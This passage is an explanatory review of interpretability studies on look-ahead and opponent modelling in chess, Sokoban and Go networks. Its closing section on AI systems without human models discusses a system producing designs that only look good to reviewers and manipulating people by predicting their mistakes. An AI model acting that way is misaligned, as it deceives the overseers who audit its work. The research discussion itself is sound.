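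Pattern recognition more easily explains why L12H12 serves both the 3rd and the 5th move, since a pattern that marks mating squares need not include when the piece arrives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* describes the head's behaviour as general pattern matching across time rather than rules tied to a particular move number. The study could not determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

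Leela's mistakes are also evidence that it does not calculate reliably. Sandmann and colleagues report that 45.6% of forgotten puzzles have a solution ending in mate, and about half of those are mates in two. A search program that found such a mate would play it regardless of other considerations. T82 can represent the follow-up and still rank a quiet move higher, so any look-ahead it does lacks the certainty that p.b. associates with calculation.

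### Unusual positions and changed rules

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* recommends testing networks on positions absent from training and on modified rules. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, ran such tests on a 270-million-parameter network trained to copy Stockfish's best moves. They removed from its training data every position in which one side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. The table shows the network's results on several kinds of position.

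| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's top move | One of Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with the excluded piece sets | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Boards with 2–4 white rooks and 3–15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The small drop on puzzles shows that the network does not need to have seen the exact set of pieces. But a third queen may play no part in the combination, in which case a familiar pattern still applies. It would help to analyze separately the puzzles whose solutions involve the unusual piece. On the boards crowded with knights and rooks, the network mostly moves legally but almost never finds the best move. This suggests that its knowledge of how pieces move carries over much better than its ability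 to choose between moves. The later conference version, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, describes the network's reasoning about rules as robust and its strategic reasoning as more limited.

Full games give a similar result. In a six-player tournament against weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third at standard chess, fifth at Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, and last at Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king. But its Lichess ratings for standard chess and Chess960 were almost equal, at 1550 and 1571, which Mészáros and colleagues suggest is because human opponents also lose the benefit of memorised openings. Ruoss and colleagues had earlier found that their 9-million-parameter network dropped from 2054 in standard blitz to 1539 in Chess960 against bots. Such drops show that these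 networks rely on familiar structures, but opening knowledge and general judgement could explain them without any change in look-ahead.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect six strategic concepts in the 270-million-parameter network from Ruoss and colleagues. One type of probe recognised knight outposts with 83.6% accuracy in standard chess but 72.4% in Chess960. The researchers interpret such drops as a sign that the network memorised patterns. The probes were trained on standard positions, though, so they may have failed to transfer to Chess960 even if the network's representations of the concepts did. The concepts also describe the current position, not future moves.

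Leela itself depends to some extent on familiar arrangements. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board does not change who should win. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested this on 200,000 artificial positions and found that Leela's evaluation, on a scale from −1 to 1, changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of them and by more than 0.25 in only 0.6%. Leela was using 400 rounds of search, and more search made it more consistent, so the network without search would probably be less consistent.

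The search can also fail on composed positions. *Chess AI* (2021) reports that Leela failed to solve Plaskett's Puzzle, a famous composed study, mainly because it chose the wrong lines to search deeply. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), AlphaZero misjudged unusual positions, including one composed by the physicist Roger Penrose, but improved when it could train from such positions. The pattern-recognition explanation predicts this improvement, although a network that looks ahead could also improve this way by learning which moves to consider.

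### Removing examples from training

A high puzzle score can't show whether a network looks ahead or recognizes patterns. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization*, trained a 25-million-parameter language model only on positions and their best moves. A version trained on both puzzles and game positions solved 74.5% of a set of mates in one to three, while a version trained on game positions alone solved 2.1%. Tang attributes the high score to pattern matching, but the game-only version was trained on just 54,681 positions, compared with over 13 million for the other, and produced a legal move only 28.3% of the time. The comparison shows how much the training data matters, but not what the better version computes.

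p.b. argued that clear evidence against calculation would require control over the training data or much better tools for examining networks. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, had that control. They trained small chess language models on games in which no check ever occurs, then tested them on the first check in other games. Among the legal replies, the models ranked the move actually played first in 65–68% of games, nearly as often as models with normal training (68–71%).

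A harder test used pairs of positions and two quiet moves, one legal only in the first position and the other legal only in the second. A model that ignored the board would never get both positions right. The largest model trained without checks, with 163 million parameters, preferred the legal move in both positions in 78% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 65%. Models with normal training did so in 93–97%. The models trained without checks therefore applied much of what they had learned from other positions to a situation they had never encountered.

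Further training on one kind of check did not carry over to another. Marosi and Antal trained the smallest model on 3,072 examples of replies to knight checks, which a player cannot block. The probability it assigned to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% in new positions with knight checks, but fell from 39% to 35% in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. Training on the same number of ordinary moves caused a similar fall in the blocking positions, while training on examples of blocks raised the probability there to 89%. This resembles p.b.'s account of a network that has to learn separately that a bishop can block the mate on h6.

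These models had to learn the rules themselves, whereas Leela's program removes illegal moves. The experiment also tests immediate replies to check rather than combinations several moves long. A closer test would train a Leela-style network on games in which no piece blocks a rook's mate, then give it the g6 puzzle with a black bishop on d2. Testing other blocks, such as those on different files or against mates by other pieces, would show how far the network had generalised along Jenner's range.

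## Look-ahead in other games, with and without an opponent

In chess, any line of play longer than one move includes the opponent's moves, so it is hard to study look-ahead without also studying predictions about another player. Researchers can study look-ahead on its own in a single-player puzzle. If a network that has never had an opponent also represents its own future moves and uses them to choose its current move, such representations don't require a model of another player.

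### Reading a plan in Sokoban

Sokoban has no opponent, and nothing moves unless the player moves it. The player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

The main studies use a network design called DRC, which Arthur Guez and others introduced in 2019. DRC networks learn from rewards alone, whereas T82 learned from the results of search. Like T82, a DRC network has separate activations for each square, but it is also recurrent, carrying activations from one step of the game to the next. The version used in most experiments has three layers and runs them three times before each step.

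Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either answer can also be "never". The labels came from what the network did in the rest of the level. Across the whole board, the answers form a set of arrows, which the researchers treat as the network's plan.

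They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect probe. Using only the second layer's 32 activations for a square, the probes scored 0.91 to 0.93 for the four push directions and 0.82 to 0.83 for the four step directions. A single square of the bare board contains very little information, so a fairer control also includes the neighbouring squares. With a three-by-three patch, the probes for pushes scored 0.93 to 0.94 from the activations and only 0.40 to 0.42 from the board.

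The network's plan mainly represents what will happen on each square, with little information about at which step. When Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the network's action a fixed number of steps ahead, the activations were only slightly more useful than the board. The chess head L12H12, which serves both the 3rd and the 5th move, could therefore be part of either a plan or a stored pattern.

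In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained another network of the same design. Their probes correctly predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance. This figure is not comparable with the one for chess, where the measured effects fade around the 7th move, because a Sokoban step covers one square and no opponent can make the player abandon a route.

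### Editing the plan

The chess interventions made the correct move less likely, but none made the network choose a specific alternative. The Sokoban studies steered the network to a specific move. They took the direction that a probe associates with, for example, "push right" and added it to the activations on one square.

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network takes without interference, and a long one. At every step, they added the direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and at the start of the long route they added the direction that leads into it. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change which way a box or the player would move next in ordinary difficult levels.

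| What the researchers edited | Levels | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's walking route | 200 handmade | 90–99%, depending on the layer | Bush and colleagues |
| A box's route | 200 handmade | 56–81%, depending on the layer | Bush and colleagues |
| A box's next direction | Ordinary difficult levels | 49% | Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) |
| The player's next direction | Ordinary difficult levels | 7% | Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) |

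In the handmade levels, random directions of similar size succeeded 28–34% of the time for walking routes and 4–32% for box routes. The probes' directions did much better, but part of their success came from marking the short route as one to avoid. When Bush and colleagues left out those marks, the edits worked less often, especially for walking routes.

The 49% for boxes is an average over all the alternative directions, including many that would have ruined the level, which the network often resisted. In 82.5% of cases, at least one of the three alternatives worked. The figure for the player's direction is probably low because a separate walking route matters only while the player is not pushing a box.

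### Extra time before moving

A DRC network carries its activations forward, so researchers can give it more time by holding the player still while the network continues to process the same board. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six of these "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7% on medium-difficulty levels. When the network failed a level that it could solve with the extra time, it had pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

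Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels around this mistake. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. The network solved none of these levels without thinking steps and the vast majority with them. Editing the network's plan also let it solve some of them without thinking steps. In other levels, the plan decoded with probes became steadily more accurate over five thinking steps.

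The network also gains planning time through its own moves. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Giving the network six thinking steps removed about three quarters of these early circles. When the researchers trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty, those versions replaced much of the walking with standing still. The circles therefore seem mainly to delay a push until the plan is better.

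### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines the weights of the network from the 2024 study. For every square, the network's three layers together hold 96 numbers, each belonging to a *channel* that has the same function on every square. The paper identifies 59 channels that represent future paths. A high value in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network roughly distinguishes near moves from distant ones.

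When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

The network builds a route in four stages, which overlap in time:

1. It marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. It extends these marks square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
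3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. If two routes for the same box compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The chess studies could not determine whether T82 starts from the sacrifice or from the mate that follows it. In Sokoban, the network works from both the start and the end of its plan, as Bush and colleagues had also concluded from watching the probes' arrows develop.

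Whether this counts as search depends on whether the network compares routes. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no clear sign that the network held several plans at once, though they had low confidence in that conclusion. The later study tested a level with two equally good routes. Both were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels involved, both routes stayed active. The network can therefore hold two options and select one, but only crudely, because the path channels do not record a route's length. A shorter route usually wins because its two ends meet sooner.

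### Recurrence and a single pass

A DRC network can repeatedly apply the same rule for extending a path because it reuses its layers and keeps the unfinished plan. T82 has 15 layers with different weights and starts from scratch every turn. It would need a similar mechanism in several layers to extend a line one move at a time, although its attention heads can also connect distant squares directly. T82 has no equivalent of thinking steps, since running it again on the same position gives the same output.

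The Sokoban network keeps its plan and later carries it out, which T82 can't do. T82's representation of the rook's move to h4 is therefore closer to a forecast of a later choice, like its representation of the opponent's reply.

Planning in Sokoban does not appear to require recurrence. Bush and colleagues also studied a network with 24 blocks of layers that processes each board in a single pass. Probes for box pushes improved until about the tenth block, and probes for the player's steps improved until about the sixteenth. Editing the plan in the first block changed the route very reliably. The researchers call these results preliminary, and in two of the four levels they illustrate, the network had not formed a working plan by the tenth block. Still, this network is a closer comparison for T82 than the recurrent ones.

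### What a game without an opponent can establish

These networks represent and use future moves in games that have no opponent. Jenner and colleagues' finding that T82 uses the 3rd move is therefore not, by itself, evidence that T82 models another player.

Part of this argument also applies to the opponent's reply. In the g6 puzzle, Black has only one legal answer to the knight's check, so the capture follows from White's move as surely as a box moves when the player pushes it. A network could represent the capture as a consequence of the knight move without representing a player who chooses it. T82 may still have a player model, but being able to read a future move from the network is not enough to show that it does.

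Sokoban has no opponent, so it can't show how a network handles moves that work against its plan. Walls don't move, and the network needs only one open route, so it loses nothing by suppressing the alternatives. A chess player, however, needs an answer to every good reply. If a chess network suppressed all but the most likely reply, it could miss the one that refutes its plan. Sokoban training wouldn't teach a network to avoid this.

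Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC network on a small version of Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player along the shortest path and flee after the player eats a power pill. Probes could partly decode which squares the player would visit in the next 16 steps, but the study did not probe for the ghosts' routes. Even a successful probe for those routes would be hard to interpret, because the ghosts always follow the same program, so the network could learn their behaviour as one more rule of the game. A better experiment would train the network against ghosts that chase in different ways, then check whether the predicted routes change with the type of ghost.

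### Ladders in Go

In Go, two opponents take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In a *ladder*, the attacker leaves a group with one adjacent empty point, the defender extends the group to escape, and the attacker threatens it again. This repeats, forming a staircase of stones across the board, until the defender runs out of room at the edge. If another of the defender's stones, called a *ladder breaker*, lies in the path, the group can connect to it and escape.

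A ladder in Go seems a good place to look for predicted replies, because each side's moves are nearly forced. Go programs learn ladders late. A forum thread, *Elf OpenGo paper released*, quotes the developers of one program, who tested it on 100 ladders during training. It still made mistakes late in training, even when it searched 6,400 positions per move instead of 1,600. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022), an early study of what Go networks represent, compared their activations with the terms in human comments on 10,000 games. Those terms describe patterns on the board, not particular future moves.

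Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) investigated how Leela Zero judges ladders. Leela Zero is an open-source Go program with a 40-block network trained by the AlphaZero method. Du made 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether there was a ladder breaker. Without search, the network gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% when there was no breaker and 3.4% when there was one.

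Du then copied activations from the position with the breaker into the run without it. Copying channel 118 alone, in the first five blocks, produced 79.9% of the full effect on the move's log probability, enough to lower its probability from 39.7% to about 6%. The next most important channel accounted for 15.7% of the effect.

In this network, information can travel at most two points per block in each direction. In Du's example, the breaker's position could not affect the ladder move before the fifth block, and channel 118 already differed strongly in that block. The judgement therefore forms almost as soon as the information can arrive.

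This resembles the way a blocked route disappears in Sokoban, where negative values spread back from the obstacle. But channel 118 does not depend on there being a ladder. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no ladder, the network's choice of move changed completely, while the channel barely changed. The channel seems to detect a defending stone in a certain direction, which is a fact about the current position.

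Some other channels looked as if they were playing out the ladder, but they had no causal role in the judgement. Du concluded that Leela Zero reads ladders with simple heuristics and does not search internally. Consistent with this, the network judged ladders much less accurately when they had already run for longer, which Du attributes to the rarity of such ladders in real games. A network that worked through the moves would have no obvious reason to do worse on them.

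The study therefore gives no evidence that Leela Zero uses the defender's forced replies, although it does not rule out that the network represents them. Du did not train probes for those replies and examined only one of the four directions in detail, with a single stone as the breaker. A simple ladder may also be a poor test, because its result depends only on whether there is a stone in the path. Ladders in which the defender has several ways to escape would be more informative, since checking for that stone would not be enough to predict the result.

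## Is the predicted reply an early form of modelling another player?

The Sokoban studies show that a network can represent its own future moves without ever having had an opponent. Predicting an opponent's reply might require something more. A person who foresees that Black will take the knight on g6 would naturally explain the capture by what Black is trying to do. Whether T82 does anything comparable depends on what counts as modelling another player and on what T82 computes, which researchers only partly know.

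### Standards from philosophy and psychology

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) uses a chess computer to introduce one influential standard. A human opponent could in principle predict the computer's next move by tracing the physical processes inside it (the *physical stance*) or by following the instructions of its program (the *design stance*), but a good chess computer is too complicated for either method. The opponent does better to assume that the computer has certain goals and information, and then work out its most rational move, which Dennett calls taking the *intentional stance*. The calculation is the same whether or not the computer really has beliefs and desires.

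By this standard, any program that looks ahead through best replies comes close to modelling its opponent, since it assumes an opponent who tries to win and sees the whole board. But such a program lacks two refinements that Dennett describes. People first assume that a player is rational, then lower their estimate when they notice flaws. They may also consider what the computer knows about *them*, such as that they can't see four moves ahead.

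In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, Csibra and Gergely (1998) propose that infants predict actions in a simpler way before they understand minds. In their experiments, infants watched a small circle repeatedly jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle. The researchers then removed the rectangle. Infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it moved in a straight line, which suggests that they had expected the direct route.

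Csibra and Gergely argue that this expectation requires only an action, a goal, the physical constraints and the assumption that the action is the most sensible one available. The infant doesn't have to attribute a desire or a belief to the circle, though they concede that their data can't rule out that infants do. In their account, children later extend this method to mental states, which they need to understand someone who is pretending or acting on a false belief.

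Predicting a chess reply means inferring the opponent's move from their goal. *'Obsessed with goals'* (Csibra and Gergely, 2007) points out that a goal alone rarely determines the action. For example, a friend who wants to make coffee could begin by planting a coffee bush. This is easier in chess because the rules limit the possible replies and often only one is best.

According to simulation theory, people predict others by using their own decision-making. To predict what a friend will do, a person pretends to face the friend's decision, makes it, and expects the friend to decide the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* traces the modern theory to Robert Gordon and Jane Heal in 1986, with later work by Alvin Goldman and others. In *Rethinking the Simulation Theory* (2025), Gordon still argues against the rival view that people apply an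 implicit theory of psychology.

Nichols, Stich and colleagues, critics of the simulation account, tested whether predictions of behaviour are "cognitively penetrable", meaning that they change with what the predictor knows or believes about psychology. If people predict others' behaviour only by running their own decision-making, such knowledge should matter little. One could similarly ask whether information about the opponent would change the reply that T82 encodes.

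### The case for game structure alone

The best reply depends on the position and the rules, whoever is playing. If T82 encodes best replies, it therefore encodes facts about the position, such as a king having no escape squares. Such a fact can also be a prediction about a player, because someone who takes Dennett's intentional stance towards a perfect opponent would predict the same move from the same information. Defenders of the game-structure view can accept this and still argue that referring to a player adds nothing, since the calculation would be the same without it. That argument holds only when the encoded reply is the best one.

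They can also point out that T82's input contains no name, rating or other description of the opponent. A player model doesn't strictly need a description, though. A child who has only played against her grandfather may have learned that he never sacrifices his queen, and will expect this without being reminded who is playing. But she may just believe that queen sacrifices are bad moves. Similarly, T82 may have a model of the engine in its training games, or it may share that engine's faults without modelling it. T82 could switch between models of different opponents only if it told them apart by their earlier moves.

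Finally, T82 is a single network used for both sides, and the same engine chose both sides' moves in its training games. It is therefore not obvious why T82 would have developed the separate evaluation for the opponent that opponent-model search requires. A simulation theorist would reply that people also have only one decision-making system, which they use to predict other people's choices as well as to make their own.

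However, simulating another person usually takes more than putting oneself in their position. Someone who knows that the nearest shop has closed must set that knowledge aside to predict where a friend who hasn't heard will shop. T82 only needs to change sides. If that counts as simulation, then every chess program that uses one evaluation for both players simulates its opponent, and programs did this long before they used neural networks.

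### The case for an early form of modelling

To choose good moves, T82 has to treat the two sides as having opposite goals. When White is choosing a move, a strong square for White's rook should count in the move's favour and a strong square for Black's bishop should count against it. If T82 computes which reply is best for Black, it is predicting an action from a goal and constraints, as Csibra and Gergely think infants do.

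Predicting a reply may require very little modelling of the other player. AlphaZero's search accounts for the opponent's goal by switching the sign of a value at every move, which is hardly a model of a player. In a post about the study by Jenner and colleagues, Jenner argued that Leela could even search without explicitly representing the aim of winning anywhere in the network.

But the evidence about infants is also indirect, since it comes from how they revise their expectations when the obstacle disappears. T82 would pass a similar test if its encoded reply changed correctly when a pawn closed a bishop's diagonal. The refutation test described earlier could show whether the reply changes in this way and whether T82 uses it. Passing would meet the standard applied to infants, but it would not show that T82 attributes beliefs to anyone.

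A second argument is that T82 may predict the reply the same way it would choose a move in the opponent's place, which would resemble what Gordon and Goldman describe. According to a later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Goldman distinguishes deliberately imagining oneself in another's place from "low-level" simulation, which consists of mirroring processes. Any simulation inside a network would presumably be closer to the low-level kind.

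T82 can't run its whole policy a second time within a forward pass, so to predict the opponent's reply with its own policy, it would need a compressed version that fits into the layers before the output. This doesn't rule the idea out, because T82 also encodes its own 3rd move without a second pass. But there is no direct evidence that the two predictions share a mechanism. Researchers could test this by blocking the bishop heads and checking whether probes become worse at reading both sides' future bishop moves. Even if they did, the shared part might be only knowledge of how bishops move. If T82 did contain a copy of its own policy, using it to predict the opponent would be closer to Dennett's design stance, because T82 would be running the opponent's program.

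People may take another person's perspective when they play chess. *The Neural Correlates of Theory of Mind and their Role during Empathy and the Game of Chess* describes novices, at least, as reasoning step by step about the opponent's potential moves. In *Secret of the Masters*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared 15 experienced players aged 11 to 12 with 15 children who had no chess training. The players did better at tasks in which they judged their own view and that of an on-screen figure. However, the groups were small, and children who are good at such tasks may be more likely to keep playing chess. Even if people do take another's perspective in chess, a network could reach the same moves without doing so.

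The training games provide a more specific argument, because their moves came from a fallible engine and a network that predicts them well should learn some of that engine's mistakes. T82's value output shows signs of this. Sandmann and colleagues found that, in the forgotten puzzles, the value output nearly matches the average result if T82 goes on to play its usual moves, including the wrong ones. T82 also evaluates positions in which the opponent is to move. If the pattern holds there, T82 would rate the player's chances too highly whenever the opponent has a winning sacrifice that T82 tends to reject, as if it expected the opponent to miss the sacrifice.

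However, a network that fails to detect the sacrifice would make the same prediction. A faulty calculator that gives 7 × 8 as 54 is not modelling a pupil who makes that mistake. T82 would more plausibly be modelling another player if it represented the stronger reply but still predicted the weaker one. Forgotten puzzles show a similar mismatch inside the network, but it involves T82's own move.

### Why chess gives false beliefs little to work on

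To test whether children attribute beliefs to others, psychologists often use a story in which a character puts a toy in a box and leaves, and someone else then moves the toy to another box. A child who understands false beliefs expects the character to look in the first box. Chess has no direct counterpart, because both players can see every piece. Black can see that the knight is on g6, so Black can't reply as if it were still on its old square.

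Chess players can have false beliefs about where moves lead. In the earlier example with moves A and B, the opponent sees the board correctly but misjudges the first reply to A. The position alone does not justify the weaker reply, so predicting it requires taking the opponent's misjudgement into account. A player setting a trap relies on the same kind of mistake by leaving a piece where taking it looks good but loses. Modelling an opponent's beliefs can therefore help in chess, but self-play gives few chances to benefit from it, because the opponent usually judges moves about as well as the player does.

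Csibra and Gergely also mention that understanding minds lets people influence one another by informing, promising or pleading, while someone who understands only goals and constraints has to use physical obstacles. A chess engine influences its opponent mainly through obstacles, such as a pawn that closes a diagonal. Its moves may also mislead a human opponent, but Leela's training gave it little reason to learn how to mislead people.

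A game with hidden information would be a better place to look for models of belief. In Kriegspiel, a chess variant in which the players can't see each other's pieces, two games could have the same pieces on the same squares, but Black might have learned where White's rook is in only one of them. White's best move could then depend on what Black knows.

### What happened when researchers changed Leela's past

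The seven earlier positions are the part of the original T82's input most likely to show how well the opponent plays. When Jenner and colleagues replaced them, the output sometimes changed a lot, and they could not explain why.

This could mean that T82 adapts to its opponent, but there are simpler explanations. The opponent's last move may help the network spot threats, and the history can also affect which moves are legal. When a pawn has just advanced two squares, an enemy pawn may be able to capture it as if it had advanced only one (*en passant*). None of the extra inputs that Monroe and colleagues list for Leela's format indicates whether this capture is available. A network using this format would have to infer it from the earlier positions, so a false history could hide a legal capture or suggest an illegal one.

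The replacements were also unlike normal games. A blank history rarely occurs in the middle of a game, and eight identical boards could resemble a repeated position, which can lead to a draw. Networks often behave unpredictably on inputs unlike those in training. None of the replacements was designed to make the opponent look stronger or weaker, so the large changes provide little evidence about player modelling.

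Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned a version of T82 to ignore past positions, and it played about as well as the original in games against it. Some attention heads that they had already interpreted also seemed to keep their functions. Whatever T82 had learned from past positions therefore contributed little to its strength against an opponent like itself.

The fine-tuned network ignores earlier positions, so experiments on it could not have detected a player model that depends on the game's history, even if the original T82 had one. Sandmann and colleagues mostly kept the original network, but they did not test for such a model.

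### A network that receives the players' ratings

Maia-3, the network that imitates human players, does receive a description of both players. Monroe and colleagues turn a player's rating k into a list of 128 numbers:

e_k = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

Here e_weak and e_strong are lists that the network learns in training. A rating of 700 gives e_strong a weight of 14%, and a rating of 2500 gives it 50%. The input for every square includes one such list for each player. Maia-3 learns to predict the move that a person played, whether or not it was good. The largest version, with 79 million parameters, predicted 57.1% of the moves in a test set of 884,049 positions.

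Maia-3 is a player model because it can predict different moves in the same position for players of different strengths, and its task includes predicting their mistakes. But it predicts the move of the player whose turn it is. Its predictions may take the opponent's rating into account, since people play differently against stronger opponents, but this would not show that it represents how that opponent will reply. Monroe and colleagues describe one feature in Maia-3 as marking a key target square for an enemy pawn advance. They labelled it by looking at the positions where it was most active, and the advance may only be a threat in the current position rather than a predicted reply.

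Earlier positions help Maia-3 more clearly than they help Leela. A version with 5 million parameters predicted 54.0% of moves from the current position alone and 55.4% with seven earlier positions. Using 31 earlier positions brought no further gain. The improvement was largest for low-rated players, and Monroe and colleagues suggest that the history provides information about the player. Because the network already has the player's rating, that information would have to be something else, such as a habit or a plan. Weaker players may also react more directly to the last move, in which case the history would improve predictions for them most even if the network learned little about the individual.

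*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* shows that the rating changes how Maia-3 computes a move, even though the model's parameters stay fixed. The study used a version with 23 million parameters and 128 attention heads. It removed each head in turn at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500 and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. It then averaged the heads' layers, weighting each head by the size of its effect.

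From the lowest rating to the highest, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks that attack the king and queen, and 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It also moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper for blunders, most of which became much less likely, so the network did not simply become more confident in good moves. In knight forks, two of the later heads had four to eight times as much effect at the highest rating as at the lowest.

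The study treats skill as a single setting, so it does not vary the opponent's rating separately. It shows that a description of skill can change a network's computation, but not that Maia-3 predicts different replies from different opponents. Researchers could test this by fixing the mover's rating, changing only the opponent's, and checking whether probes decode a different reply.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

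The table compares what the two views predict in four tests. In each one, researchers would have to check the encoded reply as well as the network's own move.

| Test | If the network encodes only best replies | If the network models a player |
|---|---|---|
| Positions where the best reply differs from the one T82 would choose | The best reply is readable | The modelled player's usual reply is readable |
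| The same position after good or bad play by the opponent | The encoded reply stays the same | Weaker replies become more likely after bad play |
| Training against an opponent with a fixed fault | The encoded reply does not depend on the opponent | The encoded reply reflects the fault |
| Problems in which the opponent cooperates | The encoded reply remains hostile | The encoded reply becomes helpful |

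For the first test, researchers could train a probe on positions where T82's choice for the opponent matches the best reply, then apply it to positions where they differ. If the probe's output matched T82's choice, T82 could be simulating a player like itself or misjudging the position. Testing equally good replies would avoid some of this ambiguity. Suppose Black's king can go to f8 or h8 with the same result, but T82 nearly always picks f8 when it plays Black. A model of a player with T82's habits would then predict f8, even though the structure of the game gives no reason to expect it. Researchers would first need to check that T82's value output is the same for both replies.

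The second test requires pairs of histories that end in the same position, with the same castling rights, en passant options, repetitions and number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. In one history, the opponent misses an obvious chance to win the queen a few moves earlier, while in the other that chance never arises. The original T82 would probably show little difference between the two, but Maia-3 would be a useful comparison because it has learned from many different players.

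Training against a faulty opponent would be more informative. In the variation of the g6 puzzle with a black bishop on d2, the knight sacrifice fails because the bishop can retreat to h6 and block the mate. Researchers could train a small network against two opponents, one normal and one that never retreats a bishop, and give it a label that identifies the opponent. If White also has a safe move that draws, the network should use the label to choose that move against the normal opponent, where the sacrifice loses, and the sacrifice against the faulty one, where it wins.

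The network might learn to sacrifice whenever the label indicates the faulty opponent. Researchers should therefore leave this type of combination out of training and teach the fault through others. They should also let the network play Black. If it finds the bishop's retreat as Black but predicts that the faulty opponent will miss it, it distinguishes the best reply from the reply this opponent will play. Misjudging the position could not explain both results.

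The test with a cooperative opponent would use *helpmates*, composed problems in which Black helps White checkmate Black. In the minimax recursion, the opponent would choose the highest value for the player instead of the lowest. In the earlier example, move B is better against a hostile opponent (+1 versus 0), but move A is better with a cooperative one (+5 versus +2). A is also better against the opponent who overlooks the first reply, so the player's move alone isn't enough to distinguish help from error. The test would need positions where a helpful opponent and a careless one would reply differently.

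T82 has no input to indicate that the opponent is cooperating, so researchers would have to add one and fine-tune the network on helpmates. If training on a few rook mates carried over to knight mates, this would suggest that T82 represents the opponent's goal separately from how the pieces move. Jenner thinks it quite unlikely that Leela has a search whose goal can be changed in this way. If the training did not carry over, this would not show that T82 ignores the opponent's goal in normal chess, because that goal never changed in the original training, which therefore did not require the network to represent it separately.

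### What this means for AI without models of people

The question also matters for proposals to build AI systems that do not model people. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue that safety researchers should put more effort into such systems. They use "human models" to mean models of people's preferences and models that imitate or predict other aspects of human thought and behaviour.

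One of their reasons is that human models make a system harder to audit. If a system designs a city's transport network without knowing what people tend to approve of, a design that looks good to human reviewers is more likely to be good. If the system models people, it may have found a design that only looks good to them. A system that can predict people's mistakes and what they overlook could also manipulate them more easily.

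Chess has a simple version of this difference. In the earlier example, a program needs to know the opponent's weaknesses to choose move A, but not to choose move B. If T82 encodes only best replies, that would support the idea that some difficult tasks don't require models of people, although chess is an unusually favourable case because its rules and goal are exact.

Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that a system trained in a computer-generated environment is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on text and video made by people. T82's training games came from an engine, so any player it models is probably that engine. Such a model would still matter for their proposal, because it would mean that leaving out human data does not prevent a system from learning to predict other agents. A mechanism for predicting one kind of agent might also make it easier to learn about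 people later.

Training data can also carry information about people indirectly. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them. The 270-million-parameter chess network from Ruoss and colleagues may be an example. Its training positions came from human games, so they partly reflect which openings people choose and which mistakes they make. This doesn't show that the network models human players.

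Critics of the proposal argue that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, and less on whether people provide the feedback. The chess networks fit this view. Monroe and colleagues used the same basic design for Maia-3 and a Leela network, but trained one to predict people's moves and the other to match an engine's search. Another objection is that a much more capable system with its own goals might learn about people because doing so would be useful, even if its original task did not require it.

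Garrabrant later put more weight on oversight. It may be easier to check that a system does not think about people at all than to check that it models them without manipulating them. Such a check would need a reliable way to recognise a model of an agent inside a network. Researchers can often read the opponent's reply from T82, but they can't yet tell whether it is a prediction about a player or a fact about the position. A network trained against opponents with known faults would help. If tests confirmed that it predicts those faults, researchers would have a known player model to test their detection methods on.
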